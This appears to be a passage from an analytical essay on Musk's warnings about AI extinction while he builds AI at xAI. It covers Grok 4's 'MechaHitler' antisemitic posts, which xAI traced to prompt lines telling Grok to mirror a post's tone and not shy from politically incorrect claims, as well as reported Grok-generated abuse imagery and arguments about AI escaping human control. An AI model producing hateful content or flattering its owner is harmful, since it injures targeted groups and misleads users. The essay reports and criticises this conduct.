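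Motive matters where the case depends on somebody's word, most clearly with the assurances Musk says Altman gave him. Musk had a commercial reason to remember them in his own favor, and Altman, with control of OpenAI at stake, had just as strong a reason to forget them. Murati now runs her own AI company, and the board member who testified had already voted to fire Altman. Almost nobody who knew enough to be useful in this trial was disinterested, so the dated emails and company records deserve more weight than anyone's recollections.

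Musk's argument about the danger of AI is weaker than his argument about the broken promise. Running xAI for profit is consistent with his complaint about the promise, because xAI never took donations by promising to be a charity. But if he means that the profit motive makes AI laboratories dangerous, his objection applies to xAI as much as to OpenAI. He could reply that he tried a nonprofit first and started a company only after OpenAI betrayed him. The emails weaken that reply because they show him considering a for-profit OpenAI before any betrayal.

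## Musk's warnings of extinction while running xAI

Musk had been estimating the danger of AI for two years before he told the Oakland jury that it could kill everyone. At the Abundance Summit in 2024, he said there was "some chance that it will end humanity" and put it at 10 to 20 percent. Windows Central noted that he didn't explain where the figure came from. That October, at an investment conference in Riyadh, he said AI was "most likely going to be great", with perhaps a 10% to 20% chance "that it goes bad". In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how likely it was that killer robots would annihilate humanity. The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* quoted his answer: "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent", in five to ten years.

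Musk gave matching odds for two different outcomes. AI could go bad in many ways that leave most people alive, and only his answer to Cruz included a deadline. Someone who had estimated the outcomes separately would probably have given a lower figure for extinction by robot within a decade than for AI going badly in some way at some point. Musk seems to use "10 to 20 percent" to mean that the danger is serious but things will probably be fine. Even as a loose figure, it's alarming, because a 10 percent chance of killing everyone means, on average, about 800 million deaths.

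Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported the Riyadh remarks alongside xAI's finances in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*. The company had raised $6 billion earlier that year at a $24 billion valuation and was reportedly discussing a new round that would value it at about $40 billion.

### Grok 4 and the Hitler posts

On 9 July 2025 Musk introduced Grok 4 as "the smartest AI in the world". During the demonstration he asked whether such an intelligence would be bad or good for humanity, and said it would most likely be good. He had somewhat reconciled himself to a bad outcome, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, judged that Musk had put speed before safety while trying to overtake Altman.

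The day before, Grok had posted attacks on Jews on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism and had defended Musk earlier in the year, called Grok's latest version "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

PC Gamer quoted Musk's explanation that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". After investigating, xAI put more of the blame on itself. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the 4 July weekend the company had told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Staff then ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see which ones caused the problem, and traced the behaviour to a few lines of instructions. These included one to reflect the tone of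 the post Grok was answering and another to reply "just like a human". Willison (2025) reproduced the company's account.

The two explanations overlap, since a chatbot that copies the tone of a hateful post is being compliant, but xAI had written the instruction to copy that tone. The company deserves some credit for publishing the lines, although it found them only after the public had seen the results.

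The episode matters to the extinction debate because a few sentences of ordinary English changed a leading model's behavior in a way its makers had not foreseen, even though a rude chatbot would not itself cause extinction. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, made a video about it, *MechaHitler*, with a chapter called "a warning shot". The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had said Musk had a point about OpenAI, was more worried by the launch itself. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he wrote that Musk had "basically admitted" that he did not know how to control his own AI. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Marcus feared the combination of poorly controlled AI and an impulsive owner with leverage over governments.

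xAI had also promised to be more open than it was. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which companies agreed to disclose what their models can do and to be transparent about their risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reported eight days after the launch that xAI had released Grok 4 without a public safety report, as it had earlier versions. Writing up safety tests costs very little compared with training a model, so it's hard to blame competition for this.

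### Expansion and departures in 2026

SpaceX absorbed xAI early in 2026. Musk said the purpose was to build data centres in orbit, which he considers the cheapest way to produce computing power. By mid-March, nine of his 11 xAI co-founders had left, Fortune (2026) reported, and Musk wrote that the company "was not built right first time around" and was starting again from the foundations. The last two, Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen, left later that month, according to *Elon Musk’s last co-founder reportedly leaves xAI* (2026), which relied on Business Insider.

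Tangermann's *Cofounders Fleeing Elon Musk's xAI*, published in February when half the founders had left, is quite restrained about the departures. The line above the headline is "Peace Out", but the article reports Musk's explanation that a reorganisation had "required parting ways with some people", and adds that it was unclear who had been fired and who had chosen to go. One co-founder, Greg Yang, had stepped back because of Lyme disease. None of the departing founders Tangermann mentions gave safety as a reason, so the departures are poor evidence that xAI's own researchers thought the company reckless.

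Tangermann is much harsher about what Grok produced. He writes that deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), "often created by Grok", were flooding X, that several countries had banned the chatbot, and that xAI was facing criminal investigations. He adds that users could choose from several powerful models "that aren't tainted by CSAM scandals". A link at the foot of the page leads to another Futurism story, headlined *SpaceX Just Bought Elon Musk’s CSAM Company*.

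Tangermann also quotes Musk saying, in a video about the reorganisation, that "what matters is velocity and acceleration." Musk added that whoever moves faster will lead. Tangermann uses the quote to explain the company's plans, then moves on to the abuse images. He doesn't compare it with anything Musk has said about slowing down or about extinction, though it would strongly help a writer argue that Musk contradicts himself.

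xAI's haste had also brought it a lawsuit over its power supply. The civil rights group NAACP, with the environmental lawyers of Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center, sued over gas turbines that power its Colossus 2 data centre in the Memphis area. They said xAI had run the turbines without the necessary permits and was polluting neighbourhoods, many of whose residents are Black, that already had some of the highest asthma rates in the country. The number of turbines had grown from 27 to 57 since the suit was filed, Bode and Masnick reported on the technology blog Techdirt in June. By then the US Justice Department had taken xAI's side. It argued that shutting off the power would threaten national security, because the company's AI supports military operations. In 2018 Musk had worried that people would use AI as a weapon.

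In August SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, for $60 billion. The Information, citing five anonymous insiders, reported that Musk had told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind" and that they were there to help it catch up (cited in Pearl, 2026, *Not ‘Used to Losing’*).

### "Enjoy the ride"

Musk had by then become much more cheerful about the danger. In July 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, interviewed him at a Tesla factory in Texas. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* is about as critical of him as its title suggests, but the part about AI is calm and revealing.

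In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk guessed that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He doubted that humans would be in charge after that, any more than chimpanzees are now. When Beddoes reminded him that he had once feared people would end up as AI's pet Labradors at best, he replied, "Labradors are pretty happy creatures." He also played down the pause letter, saying he had signed it along with "like 500 people", though the press had counted more than 1,100 signatories on the day it made the news.

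Beddoes then asked whether he still believed there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that killer robots would wipe out humanity. Musk responded by talking about the heat death of the universe. She asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had the same chance of blowing up. He said people could only try to make the bad outcome less likely. That would be a fair answer from someone with no role in developing AI, but Musk is developing it himself at xAI.

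Two of Musk's remarks in the interview seem inconsistent. He repeated the familiar claim that he is powerless to stop AI: "Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't." But he also said that if a stop button existed, "we probably shouldn't press it", since he thinks AI will probably bring abundance for everyone. When he launched xAI in 2023, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could. By 2026 he apparently wasn't sure he would. A person can coherently accept a 10 or 20 percent risk of extinction for the sake of a wonderful future, although the other eight billion people who would bear that risk might want a say in the decision. But someone who wouldn't stop AI even if he could can't justify continuing on the grounds that he is unable to stop it.

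Seven weeks later Musk endorsed a slowdown in AI development, responding "Dario is right" to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The essay, published on 12 September, called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Murphy (2026) explained in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Amodei feared AI able to improve itself could advance faster than its makers' ability to control it.

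Musk could mean both what he said about slowing down and what he told Beddoes, since slowing down doesn't require stopping. His call to slow down is harder to reconcile with "velocity and acceleration", unless he wants everyone to slow down together and intends to race until they do. He took the same position in 2023, and he again had something to gain, since slower progress at the leading labs would help a company that had fallen behind.

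SpaceX also profits when its rivals speed up. Anthropic's filings with the US securities regulator revealed agreements to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's computing capacity, despite Musk's public criticism of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reported the figure in November. This weakens the theory that he backs slowdowns only to hold competitors back, because a slower Anthropic might need less of what he sells. It also means that he is helping to power the company he described to Beddoes as the current leader. (Amodei, who wrote the essay, is the one buying.)

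Musk had long warned that humans might be the "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In October, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he said this could count as success if it spread superintelligence beyond Earth, though he remained concerned about safety. This more hopeful view fits his company's plans to put data centres in space.

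Later that month Musk told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that AI might be an existential threat but that he could do nothing to stop it. According to the Russian news site Lenta.ru's summary of the interview, *Маск назвал искусственный интеллект экзистенциальной угрозой для человечества* (2026), he chose to take part rather than watch because it was more interesting and because he might be able to nudge AI in a safer direction. An edited Chinese version, Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), has "more meaningful" instead of "more interesting". The difference matters a little, because taking part could be interesting whether or not it made anyone safer. Musk's wish to be alive to see what happens suggests that curiosity is at least part of his motive.

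Musk also had a fiscal reason to want AI to arrive. Allen (2026), in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*, reported from the same interview that Musk's time cutting government spending had persuaded him that the deficit could not be solved from inside the government. In the Chinese version, he also worries that a superintelligence trained on stories about murderous machines might learn to behave like them, and he calls for more hopeful stories. That would be a safety reason for sounding cheerful, but it is also convenient for someone selling AI, and it fits badly with his habit of telling audiences about killer robots.

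### Futurism on the danger

The Futurism article that criticizes Musk's reasons for building AI is by Tangermann's colleague Landymore. It covers the meeting with Cursor's staff, where Musk reportedly said that AI would inevitably escape human control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before others did. Landymore calls this "tortured reasoning". If nobody will be able to control AI, it shouldn't matter who builds it first. He compares Musk's reasoning to believing that nuclear war is certain and rushing to build the biggest bomb.

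Musk's reasoning isn't as bad as Landymore suggests. Parents know that their children will one day be beyond their control, and most still think it matters who brings them up. Musk had filled the gap in his argument a month earlier, when he told Beddoes that it would be vanity to think he could control a vastly smarter AI, but that people should try to give it good values. Landymore makes a stronger objection when he cites Grok's record, including its racist posts and suspicious fondness for Musk, and asks why anyone would trust Musk to bring up an AI.

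Tangermann seems to take the danger of extinction from AI more seriously than he takes most of the people who talk about it. In his September articles on Trump and on Nvidia's chief executive, he seems to regard extinction as uncertain but likely enough to justify slowing down, and he doesn't dismiss warnings about it as marketing. He writes with more conviction about harms that have already occurred. Abuse images made by a chatbot are one such harm, which may be why he gives them the space in his xAI article that another writer would have given to Musk's warnings.

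### How good is the participation defence?

Several rich companies in the United States and China are building powerful AI, and none of them would stop if Musk did. If he stays out, other people will choose the values of the first superintelligence, whereas by taking part he might give it better ones, and his rivals have to listen to him. He told Beddoes that he had spent a few hours talking to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, before Hassabis published a proposal for a regulator. This reasoning is compatible with believing that the danger is great, and the greater Musk thinks it is, the more reason he has to want someone who worries about it to be among those building AI.

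Musk's rivals can offer the same defence. In Hoover Institution's *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026), Isaacson, who has been interviewing AI's leading figures for his podcast, says they feel trapped in a race that none of them can pause. Each of them may be right about the others. But a defence that works equally well for Musk, Altman and any other billionaire who starts a laboratory gives nobody a reason to prefer Musk's laboratory, and each person who acts on it makes the race a bit harder to stop.

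Musk's own history is a bigger problem for him. He told Beddoes that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Some of its staff then left to found Anthropic, and he concluded that "my actions have really accelerated AI", which he hadn't intended. So he has already tried once to make AI safer by taking part, and by his own account he sped up its development. He now reasons that "all roads lead to acceleration", so he may as well take part again, but he could equally have concluded that he is bad at predicting the effects of his involvement.

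In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, offers a less flattering explanation. He argues that Musk approaches existential risk in ways that let him justify his actions and sleep at night. Musk's shift from wanting a pause to doubting that AI can be stopped fits that explanation, but he could also have sincerely given up hope of stopping it. Nothing he has said in public shows which explanation is right.

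None of this shows that Musk is insincere when he warns about AI while building it. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* describes him as, in his own telling, a modern-day Cassandra, good at predicting the future but doomed to be disbelieved. Unlike Cassandra, he is helping to build what he warns about, but if he is sure that others will build it anyway, trying to build a safer version might be worthwhile.

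### Building AI and building it carelessly

Musk can do good by building AI only if xAI is more careful than its competitors or makes them more careful. If xAI is only as careful as they are, he has just added another company to the race, and if it is less careful, he has made things worse by his own standard. The complaint that xAI builds AI carelessly is therefore much harder for him to answer than the complaint that he builds AI at all.

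Some of the evidence has little to do with extinction. The Memphis turbines concern clean air and permits, and the court had not decided that case when the Justice Department stepped in. The abuse images are a disgrace whatever one thinks about superintelligence. Still, both suggest that xAI puts things into use first and deals with the consequences later, which is a bad habit for anyone building something that might kill everybody. The missing safety report is more direct evidence, because xAI had promised this kind of disclosure and outsiders need it to judge whether a model is dangerous.

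Fortune wrote that xAI appeared to be breaking from industry standards by releasing Grok 4 without such a report, so on this count xAI seems to have been less careful than its rivals. Grok's instructions were another lapse. Musk told Beddoes that the most important thing for AI safety is for AI to be "maximally truth-seeking" and curious. But the instructions that xAI blamed for the Hitler posts, as Willison reproduced them, were to keep replies engaging and match the tone of the post Grok was answering, which fits poorly with that plan.

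Musk has a sensible proposal for making the whole industry more careful. He wants the leading companies, including the Chinese ones, to hold a call every week or two and to give competitors a week or two to test each new frontier model before its release. If competitors found something dangerous and the model's maker did nothing, they would alert the government. Competitors understand the technology and have an incentive to find fault with one another. When Beddoes asked whether he had proposed this, Musk said he had suggested it to Hassabis and would talk to Amodei too. He agreed that it should happen immediately and said that six months was "a long time". xAI could start without anyone's agreement by letting its rivals test the next Grok.
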